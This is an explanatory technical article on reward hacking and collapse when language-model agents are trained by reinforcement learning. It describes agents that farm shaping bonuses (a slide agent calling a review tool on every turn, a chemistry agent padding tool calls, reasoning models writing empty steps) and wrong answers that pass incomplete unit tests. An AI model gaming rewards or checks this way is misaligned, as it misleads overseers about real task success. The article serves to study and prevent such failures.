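# Reward hacking and collapse when language-model agents are trained on verifiable or shaped rewards

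## How agents are trained by reward, and where partial credit enters

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes the behaviour that led to better scores more probable. Developers now use it to turn language models into agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, such as repairing software or running an errand across several apps. The score usually comes from an automatic check at the end. Because attempts often fail that check, many developers add smaller rewards for progress along the way. Some training runs result in reward hacking, where the agent finds a way to collect reward without doing the task, collapse, where its success rate climbs for a while and then falls to zero, or both.

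### The agent, its attempts and the final check

Much of the evidence comes from a few simulated environments. ALFWorld is a text game set in a household, where the agent reads a description of a room and types commands to find an object and put it where the task requires. WebShop is a mock online store where the agent looks for a product that matches a written request. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, a study of 74 training runs, Wang (2026) gave the ALFWorld agent up to 50 steps, with a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. The WebShop agent had 15 steps and earned a score between 0 and 1 for how well its purchase matched the request. In AppWorld, the agent writes and runs Python code to operate nine simulated apps. A set of unit tests (small programs that each check one fact) then checks the result.

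The loop is the same in all of them. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it for AppWorld. The model receives a task and proposes an action, the environment executes the action and returns output, and this repeats until the model stops or runs out of turns or text. One complete attempt, including both the agent's steps and the environment's replies in sequence, is a trajectory. The policy is the model itself, seen as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. Tokens are word fragments that the model picks one at a time, and an AppWorld trajectory in this study could run to 50 turns and about 32,000 tokens. Training adjusts the probabilities of the agent's own tokens only, since the agent did not write the environment's replies.

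The agent receives an outcome reward at the end of an attempt, a single number for success or failure. If a program computes this number by a fixed check, such as a unit test or a comparison with a known answer, it is a verifiable reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, contrasts verifiable rewards with scores from a learned model of human preferences and scores from a second language model acting as judge. An agent can't raise its score on a fixed check through flattery, but the check can be incomplete, and it usually gives little information about why an attempt failed.

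### How GRPO turns scores into an update

Most of the agents in question learn through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. Older methods trained a second network to estimate how well an attempt ought to go, and then compared the actual score with that estimate. GRPO drops the second network. It lets the current policy attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with one another:

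Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation + ε)

Rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, and Aᵢ is its advantage. The mean and standard deviation are computed over the rewards in the group, and ε is a tiny constant (10⁻⁶ in Wang's software) that prevents division by zero. The next update makes the attempt's tokens more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the effect is stronger the further Aᵢ is from zero.

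Take four attempts at one ALFWorld task, of which the first succeeds. The rewards are 10, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 2.5. The differences from the mean are 7.5 for the success and −2.5 for each failure. Their squares average 18.75, so the standard deviation is about 4.33. The success gets an advantage of 7.5 / 4.33, or about +1.73, and each failure gets −2.5 / 4.33, or about −0.58. (Some software divides the squares by three instead of four, which gives +1.5 and −0.5.)

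If the reward for success were 1 instead of 10, the mean, the differences and the standard deviation would all be ten times smaller, and the advantages would not change. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is called standard-deviation normalization, therefore removes the scale of the rewards. This is convenient when success is the only reward, but it causes problems when a group contains only small shaping rewards.

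A variant called mean-only normalization subtracts the mean but leaves out the division. The choice affects which tasks dominate training. When one attempt in 32 succeeds, the division gives that attempt an advantage of about 5.6, against 0.97 without it. Pu and colleagues regard the large value as a defect, because a single lucky trajectory then dominates its group. But the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that without the division, a hard question with only a few correct answers counts for less, even though those rare answers may be just what the model should learn from.

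Under an outcome reward, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a sensible opening move in a failed attempt becomes less likely along with the mistake that caused the failure. These errors tend to average out over many attempts, because sensible moves appear more often in successful ones, but this happens slowly when each attempt has 50 steps.

Training can also include a KL penalty, which pulls the policy back towards its starting point. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when they match, and grows as the current policy puts probability on outputs to which a reference model (usually the model before this training) assigns low probability. *DeepSeekMath* subtracts this divergence, multiplied by a coefficient β, from the quantity that training maximizes. Because the penalty is in the training loss and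 not in the reward, it does not change the advantages.

The other is entropy, which measures how spread out the policy's choices are:

H = −Σ π(v) log π(v)

where π(v) is the probability of token v and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69; a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. Training that keeps reinforcing the same successes tends to drive entropy down, and then the attempts in a group start to look alike. Pu and colleagues ran their AppWorld training with and without a light KL penalty, once each. The runs were nearly identical for the first half. After about step 70 of 90, entropy in the run without the penalty fell to 0.038 and its success on development tasks levelled off at 81.6%, while the other run held an entropy of 0.217 and reached 87.3%. So low entropy can cost something, but a nearly deterministic policy that still completes four tasks in five has not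 collapsed.

### Groups in which every attempt fails

If all the rewards in a group are equal, each one equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The group uses computing time but contributes nothing to the update except the KL penalty. This happens when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, and the all-fail case is the more common one early in training on long tasks. *TRCA* (2026), which proposes a way to score individual steps, sets the advantage in such groups to exactly zero to avoid amplifying rounding noise. It also notes that failed attempts can differ in ways the final check cannot rank, since one may have got within a step of the goal while another never left the first room.

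How often does a group contain both outcomes? If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p and the group has G attempts, all of them fail with probability (1−p)^G and all succeed with probability p^G. The chance of a mixed group is what remains:

P(mixed) = 1 − (1−p)^G − p^G

| Success rate p | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.9% | 7.7% | 27.5% |
| 0.05 | 18.5% | 33.7% | 80.6% |
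| 0.20 | 58.9% | 83.2% | 99.9% |
| 0.50 | 87.5% | 99.2% | over 99.9% |

At a success rate of 5%, about four groups in five provide no learning signal when G is 4, and about two in three when G is 8. The formula is symmetric, so the proportions are the same for a task that the agent solves 95% of the time. Pu and colleagues saw both extremes in their training logs. With groups of 32, all-fail groups disappeared within about ten steps, and all-success groups dominated later, as the average training reward passed 0.99.

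It is unclear whether groups that give no training signal do any harm beyond wasting computing. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tracked two GRPO variants across training checkpoints and found that the share of problems with no correct attempt correlated strongly with lower relative performance (r = −0.86). I would not treat that correlation as evidence of cause, since a weaker model fails more problems outright however the training method handles them. Pu and colleagues offer more direct evidence. When they retrained their AppWorld agent with groups of 8 attempts instead of 32, task success fell by 16.4 percentage points. But the smaller groups also gave the agent only a quarter of the practice, so the drop can't be attributed only to groups without a signal.

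One remedy is to use larger groups, but this takes a lot of compute. Groups of 32 on 90 tasks require 2,880 full trajectories per update, and a task with a 1% success rate would need about 160 attempts for an 80% chance of a mixed group. Another remedy is to discard the uniform groups and draw more tasks until there are enough mixed groups. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the trainer still has to generate the attempts in full before it can tell which groups to discard.

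Partial credit can provide a training signal even when no attempt fully succeeds. Suppose that eight unit tests judge a coding task and that four attempts pass 5, 3, 3 and 1 of them. Under a pass-or-fail reward, all four score zero and the group produces no update. If the reward is instead the fraction of tests passed, the scores are 0.625, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.125, the standard deviation is about 0.18, and the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The resulting update is about as strong as one from a group that contains a full success. An outcome reward with additions such as partial credit is a shaped reward, and it is dense when most steps carry such an addition.

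This is the usual reason for adding partial credit, and it is a good one within limits. In this example, though, no attempt solved the task. The +1.41 went to the attempt that passed the most tests, and whether passing five of eight is a step toward passing all eight depends on the task. Pu and colleagues' main objection is that a partial score may reward progress that still leads the trajectory in the wrong direction. A graded score also makes it harder to distinguish groups that provide a training signal from those that don't. *Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026) observes that it can leave a tiny nonzero variance in a group that is, for training purposes, already saturated.

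### Shaping that preserves the goal

Concern about partial credit long predates language models. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm, in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, collecting reward during the part of each lap when it was heading towards the goal.

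Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, show how an agent can exploit a bonus for progress. In the example, the agent moves along a short row of positions, with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal at one end and −1 for every move. If each move towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward gives +2 and a step back gives −1, for a net gain of 1. The agent can repeat these two steps until its total reward exceeds what it would get by reaching the goal.

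The fix is to subtract as much for a step back as the bonus adds for a step forward. Each position gets a score, which rises by 3 with a step forward and falls by 3 with a step back, and the agent's bonus is the change in score. With the penalty of 1 per step, going forward and then back now earns +2 and then −4. The total is −2, the same as without the bonus.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell turned this idea into a theorem in 1999. Let Φ(s), the potential, be a score that depends only on the state s the agent is in. Potential-based shaping adds to the reward for moving from s to s′ the term

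F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. Language-model training nearly always sets γ to 1, according to Yang and colleagues. In that case the terms along a trajectory s₀, s₁, …, s_T cancel in pairs:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

When the shaping rewards are summed over an attempt, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, leaving the last potential minus the first. If the terminal state's potential is set to zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every attempt from that starting state. An agent therefore cannot increase its total shaping reward by looping through the same states.

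The theorem is that a policy is optimal with the added terms if and only if it is optimal without them. Shaping subtracts the same amount, Φ(s), from the long-run value of every action available in state s, so the order of the actions does not change. As Klassen notes, this holds for the values under any policy, not only an optimal one, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too.

The guarantee holds only if Φ is a fixed function of the state, which the policy cannot alter by changing its behaviour. This condition matters a great deal for language models. Wang's shaping reward breaks it, although the reward looks potential-based. At each step the agent had to predict features of what it would observe next, a program scored the prediction between 0 and 1, and the agent received 0.1 times the change in that score. These rewards telescope, so they could add or subtract at most 0.1 over a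 whole trajectory, compared with 10 for success. But the theorem does not apply, because the score measured the policy's own predictions, which a policy can improve by staying where nothing surprising happens.

The theorem also covers only which policies are best, not how a particular algorithm learns one of them from small groups of attempts.

### Hacking, collapse and drag

Reward hacking means gaining measured reward in a way that does not serve, or that harms, the task the reward was meant to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal treatment in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call the measured reward the proxy, and say that a proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. Their example is a robot cleaning a house with three rooms, all equally worth cleaning. If the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks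 cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although cleaning those two rooms is worth twice as much. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, even though it still leaves out the kitchen.

That second case is fragile. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the agent can choose among all policies that act with some randomness, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank policies exactly as the true reward does or rate all policies equally. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this result and corrects a companion result about finite sets of policies. In the corrected version, a useful unhackable proxy exists for a finite set, provided the policies' patterns of behaviour do not all lie on one line. A language model's probabilities vary continuously, so the first result applies more closely to it.

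Calling a proxy reward hackable only means that some change in policy would raise it while lowering the true reward. Whether training finds such a change is an empirical question, and answering it requires a criterion for when hacking has occurred. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a strict criterion, under which the trained policy must do worse on the true reward than the base policy it is compared with. An agent that collects more step bonuses while its real success rate stays the same does not meet this criterion, though it does count as hacking under the broader definition. The broader definition is more useful here because it lets us identify an exploit whether or not it lowers true performance.

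Collapse is a large, sustained fall in task success during training, often to zero, and drag is a lasting but partial shortfall. In Wang's runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, the model trained without the prediction reward solved 44.1% of 140 ALFWorld games, averaged over three runs. With the prediction reward described above, one run collapsed, ending at 0.7%. A variant that rewarded improvement in prediction accuracy ended at 32.1%, which looks like drag, though its margin of error overlaps those of two of the three runs without the reward.

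Hacking and collapse often occur together, but either can occur without the other. Skalse and colleagues describe the typical curve, in which proxy and true reward rise together until the true reward suddenly drops and the proxy keeps rising. An example of hacking without collapse would be a coding agent that solves 40 of 100 tasks, then learns to pass the tests on 20 of the rest without solving them. Its measured success would rise to 60 while its real success stayed at 40.

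Wang also reports a case of collapse without hacking. A separate training loss taught an 8-billion-parameter model to make predictions by directly raising the probability of the correct text, so the model had no prediction reward to exploit. In one run, success reached 34.4%, then fell to zero between steps 15 and 20 and stayed there through 27 consecutive evaluations.

A second run of the same recipe, with a different random seed, also fell to a success rate of zero and stayed there for three evaluations. It then recovered without intervention and finished at 85.0% on the 140-game test. A policy can therefore have a success rate of zero without being in an absorbing state, which is one that further training does not leave. At the third zero, the success rates of the two runs would have looked much the same.

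## How agents farm partial credit

Agents treat a reward for partial progress as a goal in itself when they can earn it without getting closer to completing the task. An early example was Randløv and Alstrøm's cycling agent, which rode in circles.

Suppose that a safe action pays b every time. A useful but harder action pays g when it succeeds, which happens with probability p, and costs c when it fails. Looking only at the next step, the safe action pays better whenever

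b > pg − (1 − p)c

Early in training p is low, so the safe action can earn more on average even if g is many times larger than b. As the safe action becomes more probable, the agent practices the harder one less, so p stays low. If the agent can repeat the safe action without limit, it has no incentive to return to the task.

### The slide agent's review loop

Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026), in *Learning to Present*, trained an agent to make business presentations. They started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7.6 billion parameters, and trained small added matrices amounting to about 0.5% of that number. The agent had up to 35 turns and 14 tools, which let it search the web, write an outline, create and edit slides, review the deck and finalize it. An automatic pipeline, partly rules and partly a language model acting as judge, rated the deck's quality Q between 0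 and 1. Each step then paid

r = (Q_new − Q_old) + r_action

where r_action was 0.01 for any successful tool call, −0.02 for a failed one and 0.1 for successfully finalizing the deck.

Training used GRPO with two attempts per group and no KL penalty. A short run of 200 steps, on prompts from three expert demonstrations, produced a working agent with an average quality of 0.689. A longer run used 48 demonstrations and went on for 1,000 steps:

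| Training steps | Average training reward | Test result at a saved checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | −0.953 | |
| 150–199 | −0.655 | |
| 200–249 | −0.593 | Step 200: quality 0.724, 95.8% of decks completed |
| 250–299 | −0.375 | |
| 300–349 | −0.238 | Step 300: quality 0.0, none completed |
| 400–449 | −0.105 | |
| 500 onwards | −0.08 to −0.13 | Step 1,000: quality 0.0, none completed |

At step 300, the agent made two productive calls and then called the review tool on each of the remaining 33 turns. By step 1,000, it called the review tool on all 35 turns and made no slides. The tool returns success whatever state the deck is in, so the agent collected 35 × 0.01 = 0.35, the total that Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam recorded.

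The training reward kept rising while the agent lost the ability to make slides. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam mistook the high variance in rewards at step 300 for a sign of healthy variety until they tested the checkpoint.

Yet the review loop earned far less than other behaviour could under the formula. The agent at step 200 used about 22 turns per deck. If the deck started near zero quality and all those calls succeeded, the agent would have earned roughly 0.72 from quality, 0.21 from successful calls and 0.10 for finalizing. The total of 1.03 is almost three times the review loop's reward. Even on a single step, adding a slide that raises quality by 0.10 earns more on average than a review if the call succeeds more than 23% of the time. A small edit that raises quality by 0.01 must succeed more than 75% of the time to do the same, and a web search always earns less immediate reward than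 a review because it changes no slide.

The 0.01 bonus may therefore not be the main cause. The function that computed rewards for GRPO used harsher penalties, subtracting 2 for output with no readable tool call and 1 for a call that failed. If a safe action earns 0, an action that fails one time in ten, with a penalty of 1, must earn more than 0.11 when it succeeds to have a higher expected reward.

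The reward log is further evidence of this. Its highest average is 0.000, but an agent that earned 0.01 for every review should have ended slightly above zero. The minimum and maximum values in the log (−1.188, −0.313, −0.063 and so on) are all multiples of 1/16, rounded to three decimals, as they would be if each were an average of 16 scores of 0, −1 or −2. If so, every successful call counted as 0 in training, whether it built a slide or reviewed an empty deck. The paper does not draw this conclusion, but it would explain both halves of the run. Learning to make valid calls helped the agent at first, and making only the call that cannot fail was then the surest way to avoid invalid ones.

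With two attempts per group, dividing by the standard deviation gives the better attempt an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however small the gap between their rewards. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam list this, the missing KL penalty and the flat bonus as causes of the collapse. They did not rerun the training with any of the three changed, so it is unclear which mattered most.

### The part the shaping theorem never covered

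*Learning to Present* describes its step reward as potential-based shaping, and so guaranteed to preserve the best policy. The quality change does have that form, with Q as the potential and γ = 1, so an agent gains nothing by deleting a slide and remaking it.

The flat bonus is not a difference between two potentials. A successful review and a failed edit both leave the deck unchanged, but the reward is 0.01 for the review and −0.02 for the edit. If the potential depended only on the deck, both actions would get the same reward when taken from the same deck.

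This changes which policies earn the most reward. If two agents make identical decks, but one finalizes on turn 22 and the other calls the review tool 13 more times before finalizing on turn 35, the second earns 0.13 more.

The theorem is also difficult to apply here because it concerns terms added to a separate task reward, and removing the quality change from this formula leaves only the flat bonus. A strict application, with the potential set to zero at the end of the episode, would preserve the best policy for collecting bonuses. The quality change was useful in *Learning to Present* because it served as the task reward itself, given in parts over the episode.

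### Rewards that never charge for extra calls

An agent can also farm rewards for task coverage. Many tool-using agents earn credit for recall, the share of required calls or sub-tasks that appear in the attempt. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) points out that every additional call then raises the chance of a match and carries no penalty.

*One Policy Is Enough* (2026) tested this on a 7-billion-parameter agent that answers chemistry questions with tools. The questions needed 3.15 calls on average. After 100 training steps on a recall reward, the agent made 18.33 calls per question, and half of them repeated a tool it had already used. It reached 98.25% recall, the highest of any version, but in 97% of episodes it hit its call limit without answering. Three other versions also rewarded precision, the share of the agent's calls that were needed. They stayed within 0.1 of the required number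 of calls and always finished. The comparison changed only the reward, so it is better evidence of cause than the slide agent's single long run.

The usual combination of recall and precision is their harmonic mean, called F1. *ASTRA* (2026) applies it to sub-tasks. If an agent solves n̂ of n sub-tasks with c tool calls, recall is n̂/n, precision is n̂/c, and

F1 = 2n̂ / (n + c)

For a job with four sub-tasks, an agent that solves three with three calls scores 0.86, while one that solves three with twelve calls scores 0.38. The penalty for extra calls can also be too strong. An agent that solves all four sub-tasks with twelve calls scores only 0.50, less than the agent that solved three with three calls. *ASTRA* reports an extreme case in which rewarding precision alone made the number of turns drop sharply.

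Rewarding precision helps only if the program that counts matches detects repeats. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques and rewarded similarity to human critiques. Under a recall reward, the model wrote far too many critiques and its benchmark results got worse. F1, which combines precision and recall, worked for longer, but late in training the model repeated identical critiques, and its step reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The paper fixed this by instructing the language model that computed the similarity to check for repeated arguments first.

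*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a similar weakness in rewards for good working habits. One check had a judge look for repeated attempts to fix and retry, but an agent could mislead the judge by running the same test command several times. The remedy was to add programmed checks for repetition and for commands that do nothing. These checks can subtract 1 from a step's reward but never add to it, so the agent cannot farm them. This works as a supplement to rewards for real progress. On its own, a reward that can never exceed zero would favour any action certain to avoid the penalty, which seems to be why the slide agent ended up reviewing an empty deck.

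### Learned graders of reasoning steps

The steps in mathematical reasoning are written arguments, and no simple program can check whether each one is right. Developers can instead train a process reward model, a network that scores every step of a solution and so gives dense feedback even on problems without a known answer.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used rule-based checks instead of neural reward models to train its reasoning models on reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that neural reward models, whether they score the outcome or the steps, had proved susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training, and that retraining them takes substantial computing. This explanation carried weight because the models were successful, but it reports engineering experience and does not isolate a mechanism.

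*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), found that step graders often beat whole-solution graders at choosing among existing answers, but their advantage during reinforcement learning was less clear. A likely reason is that choosing only involves answers the model has already written, whereas training keeps shifting the model towards whatever the grader overrates.

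In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a reward of 5 for a correct final answer, plus a grader's score of up to 1 for each step. Six steps scored at 0.9 were therefore worth more than a correct answer. The trained model wrote long chains of short, empty steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. In one solution, steps made of words like "ready" and "nothing" scored only 0.12 or 0.13, but each still added to the total, which reached 146.42.

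The labels in the grader's training data may have contributed. Gao and colleagues marked a step as correct if at least one of eight continuations from that point reached the right answer. Continuations can still reach the right answer after an empty step that follows sound work, so the empty step can get the same label as a useful one.

One attempted correction subtracts a threshold from every score and caps the result at zero, so no step can add to the total. Another rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The later terms cancel when the rewards are summed, as in potential-based shaping, so extra steps at the end no longer raise the credit for earlier ones.

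### The sum of step scores against the minimum

Summing matters because of how reinforcement learning normally assigns credit. A step receives its own reward plus all the rewards that come after it:

Gₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₙ

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame this sum for the hacking of step graders. Their method, PURE, replaces it with the lowest score still to come:

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) for every step up to and including the worst one, and 0 after it

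PURE is based on the idea that a chain of reasoning is only as good as its weakest step. It uses a smooth approximation of the lowest step score that gives low scores much more weight, so the rest of the training software can stay the same.

The scores below come from one of their training examples, a wrong solution with nine steps. The first three steps plan the solution and the other six carry it out. The last column shows the result of applying the exact minimum.

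| Step | Grader's score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

Under the sum, training on this wrong solution makes planning more likely and every attempt at calculation less likely. If this update happens often enough, the model learns to plan and never calculate. Cheng and colleagues observed this in a trigonometry problem, where the model listed seven steps of advice, each with a heading, and never put in a number. Under the minimum, no step gets positive credit, and padding adds no credit. Another planning step with a score of 0.90 would raise the first step's credit from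 2.54 to 3.44 under the sum, but leave it at −0.70 under the minimum.

However, using the minimum score has its own bias toward solutions that contain little for the grader to mark down. If the model stopped after step 3, its lowest score would be 0.75 instead of −0.70.

Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on about 8,000 problems. Before training, the model averaged 39.5% on five benchmarks. Training with summed scores collapsed at step 25, and the average fell to about 30% by step 80. A second run with summed scores also collapsed at step 25, even though a tenth of its problems had a verifiable reward for the final answer.

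With the minimum and no verifiable reward, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. *Stop Summation* gives the best checkpoint an average of 49.3%, but the five scores it lists average 48.3%, the same as for a model trained only on verifiable rewards. This run also failed, around step 270. The grader's reward rose while the share of correct answers, which the software logged but did not use, fell sharply. The model had learned to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the grader's design. It scores each step from the preceding text, so it cannot detect that no solution will follow. They saw the same failure in every run that relied on the grader alone.

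The most successful run, which combined the minimum with verifiable rewards on a tenth of the problems, remained stable and reached 53.3%. Most of its gain over the run without verifiable rewards came from one competition set, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% compared with 60.0%. These better results all come from separate runs started from the original model. Cheng and colleagues report no attempt to recover a collapsed model.

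Even the combined recipe failed under some settings. One run with a general 7-billion-parameter model doubled the weight of the grader's scores, and accuracy collapsed at training step 365, four steps after the model first produced long, repetitive answers that the final check accepted as correct. In another variant, the comparison baseline penalized solutions with many steps. The software split solutions into steps at blank lines, so the model stopped writing blank lines and produced a single enormous step.

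### Rises, falls and the role of tuning

Some of these models improved before they failed, and others only got worse.

| Run | Before training | Best result | After the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide agent, 48 demonstrations | 0.544 | 0.724 (step 200) | 0.0 (step 300) |
| Gao and colleagues, raw step scores | 24.9% | no gain reported | 11.2% (epoch 1) |
| Gao and colleagues, normalized step scores | 24.9% | 29.7% (epoch 2) | 12.4% (epoch 5) |
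| Cheng and colleagues, sum | 39.5% | no gain reported | about 30% (step 80) |
| Cheng and colleagues, minimum, grader only | 39.5% | 48.3% or 49.3% | correct answers fell sharply (step 270) |

The slide agent's starting figure is approximate because the paper lists the untrained model in its comparison as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without "Coder" in the name. Quality probably still rose early in training, since it went from 0.623 at step 100 to 0.689 at step 200 in the shorter run. *One Policy Is Enough* reports the chemistry agent's results only after training, so they show the outcome of training on a recall reward but not whether the agent was better at some point during training.

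Poor tuning could explain much of the slide agent's collapse. The run used groups of two, which give a very coarse signal, and had no KL penalty. The missing penalty is not enough to cause a collapse, since Pu and colleagues' AppWorld agent also trained without one and did not collapse, but it may have made this collapse more likely. The reward, rather than the tuning, explains why the agent settled on the review tool in particular, because that tool was always safe to call.

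Poor tuning is a weaker explanation for the results of Gao and colleagues. With the same model and training method, a reward for correct answers alone raised accuracy to 30.6%, and adding step scores with both corrections raised it to 31.4%. The setup could evidently train the model without a collapse. A smaller weight on the raw step scores might have delayed the collapse, but the combined reward would still have rewarded empty steps.

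Comparing the sum with the minimum is complicated because summing also makes the credits larger, and the gap grows with the number of steps. In the nine-step example, the largest credit is 2.54 under the sum and 0.70 in absolute value under the minimum. Larger credits produce larger updates, which can destabilize training even when they point in a sensible direction. Cheng and colleagues count the narrower range as one of the minimum's advantages. Some of the collapse at step 25 may therefore come from the size of the updates, and a lower learning rate might have postponed it. The habit of planning without calculating is harder to attribute to update size, because it follows from which steps received positive credit.

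## When the final check itself can be fooled

If a developer drops the step bonuses and rewards only the final result, an agent can no longer exploit those bonuses, but the final check can still accept wrong work. Unit tests, for example, cover only some inputs. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repair tasks, in which 28.5% of the tasks accepted an incorrect patch.

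If a wrong answer passes the final check, GRPO reinforces it as much as a correct one. Suppose one of four attempts is correct, one is wrong but passes, and two fail. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. On a harder task where only the wrong answer passes, its advantage is +1.73, the same as a correct answer would get if it alone passed. Training therefore reinforces a shortcut most strongly on tasks the model cannot yet solve, because there are no correct attempts to reinforce alongside it. Once every attempt passes, the advantages are all zero, so training can no longer bring the correct answers back.

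### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), worked out when this process lowers real performance. They assume a check that gives only pass or fail, never changes during training and never rejects a correct answer. A hack is then a wrong answer that passes the check. They also assume that the policy follows the exact gradient of the reward in continuous time, without sampling noise.

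Let p be the probability that an answer passes, and q the share of passing answers that are hacks. Correct answers then have probability p(1 − q). With a prime for the rate of change during training, that probability changes at the rate

(1 − q)p′ − pq′

The first term is the correctness gained as more answers pass. The second is the correctness lost as hacks make up more of the passing answers. Proposition 3.1 states that measured reward rises while correctness falls over some stretch of training if and only if, at some moment,

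pq′ > (1 − q)p′

Correct answers can become more common even as hacks make up a growing share of passing answers. If the pass rate rises from 40% to 80% while the hacked share of passing answers rises from 25% to 40%, correct answers still rise from 30% to 48% of all answers.

Their simplest example has one prompt and three possible answers: one correct, one a hack and one that the check rejects. Each answer has its own adjustable score. Training reinforces each passing answer in proportion to how often the model already gives it, so the hacked share grows only if the hack starts out more common than the correct answer. Following the equations from one starting point gives these probabilities:

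| Stage | Correct | Hack | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Correct answers at their peak | 12.5% | 57% | 31% |
| 99% of answers pass | 4% | 95% | 1% |

Wrong answers that pass the check do not always take over. If the correct answer starts at 30% and the hack at 10%, the two columns swap, and the hack rises slightly at first and then dies out.

A language model has no separate score for each answer, and an update that favours one kind of answer also changes the others. Moya and colleagues show that, in general, the hacked share grows exactly when

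(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

where s_H, s_G and s_N are the average directions in which the parameters must move to make hacks, correct answers and rejected answers more probable. The second term is never negative, and for given directions it grows with the hacked share. The first can have either sign. It is positive when the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct ones, which Moya and colleagues call leakage. In their simulations of simple one-step decisions, a hacked share of 30% at the start was enough for correctness to rise and then fall, even though correct answers were in the majority. Correctness fell throughout when the share started at 50%, and kept improving when it started at 10%.

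Something like leakage may also affect how soon hacking starts. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) used a language model as judge instead of a pass-or-fail check, and added a bonus for a chosen feature of the answer. On one set of instructions, hacking began around step 116 when the bonus was for certain words, which appeared slightly more often in good answers early in training. It began around step 478 when the bonus was for self-praise, which appeared less often in good answers. The pattern held across six runs, which are too few to confirm it.

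Moya and colleagues also tested their analysis on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The task was to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the check covered only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending, so an answer that copied the hint passed. They fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO. On test prompts, 99.4% of the trained model's answers passed the check and 2.2% were correct.

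### Why more training data does not expose the errors

Moya and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee detecting this from the training logs, even with access to every prompt, answer, pass-or-fail result, probability and gradient. Two versions of a task can have the same check, with every passing answer correct in one version and some passing answers hacks in the other. Training uses only the results of the check, so both versions produce identical logs, and any alarm based on those logs must be wrong in one of them.

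The same argument applies to attempts to correct the problem. If the labels "correct" and "hack" are swapped, the logs stay the same, but an adjustment that reduced hacks now reduces correct answers. More results from the same check do not help distinguish these two cases.

This is a worst-case result over every possible labelling of the passing answers. Someone who understands the task can often rule out most labellings by reading a few answers, and Moya and colleagues accept that such knowledge breaks the argument. The argument still applies to remedies that add no knowledge of the task, such as the KL penalty. If the average divergence from the reference model is K, the probability of a hack can differ from the reference model's by at most √(K/2), or 10 percentage points when K is 0.02. This limit helps if the reference model rarely hacks, but the penalty does not favour correct answers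 over hacks.

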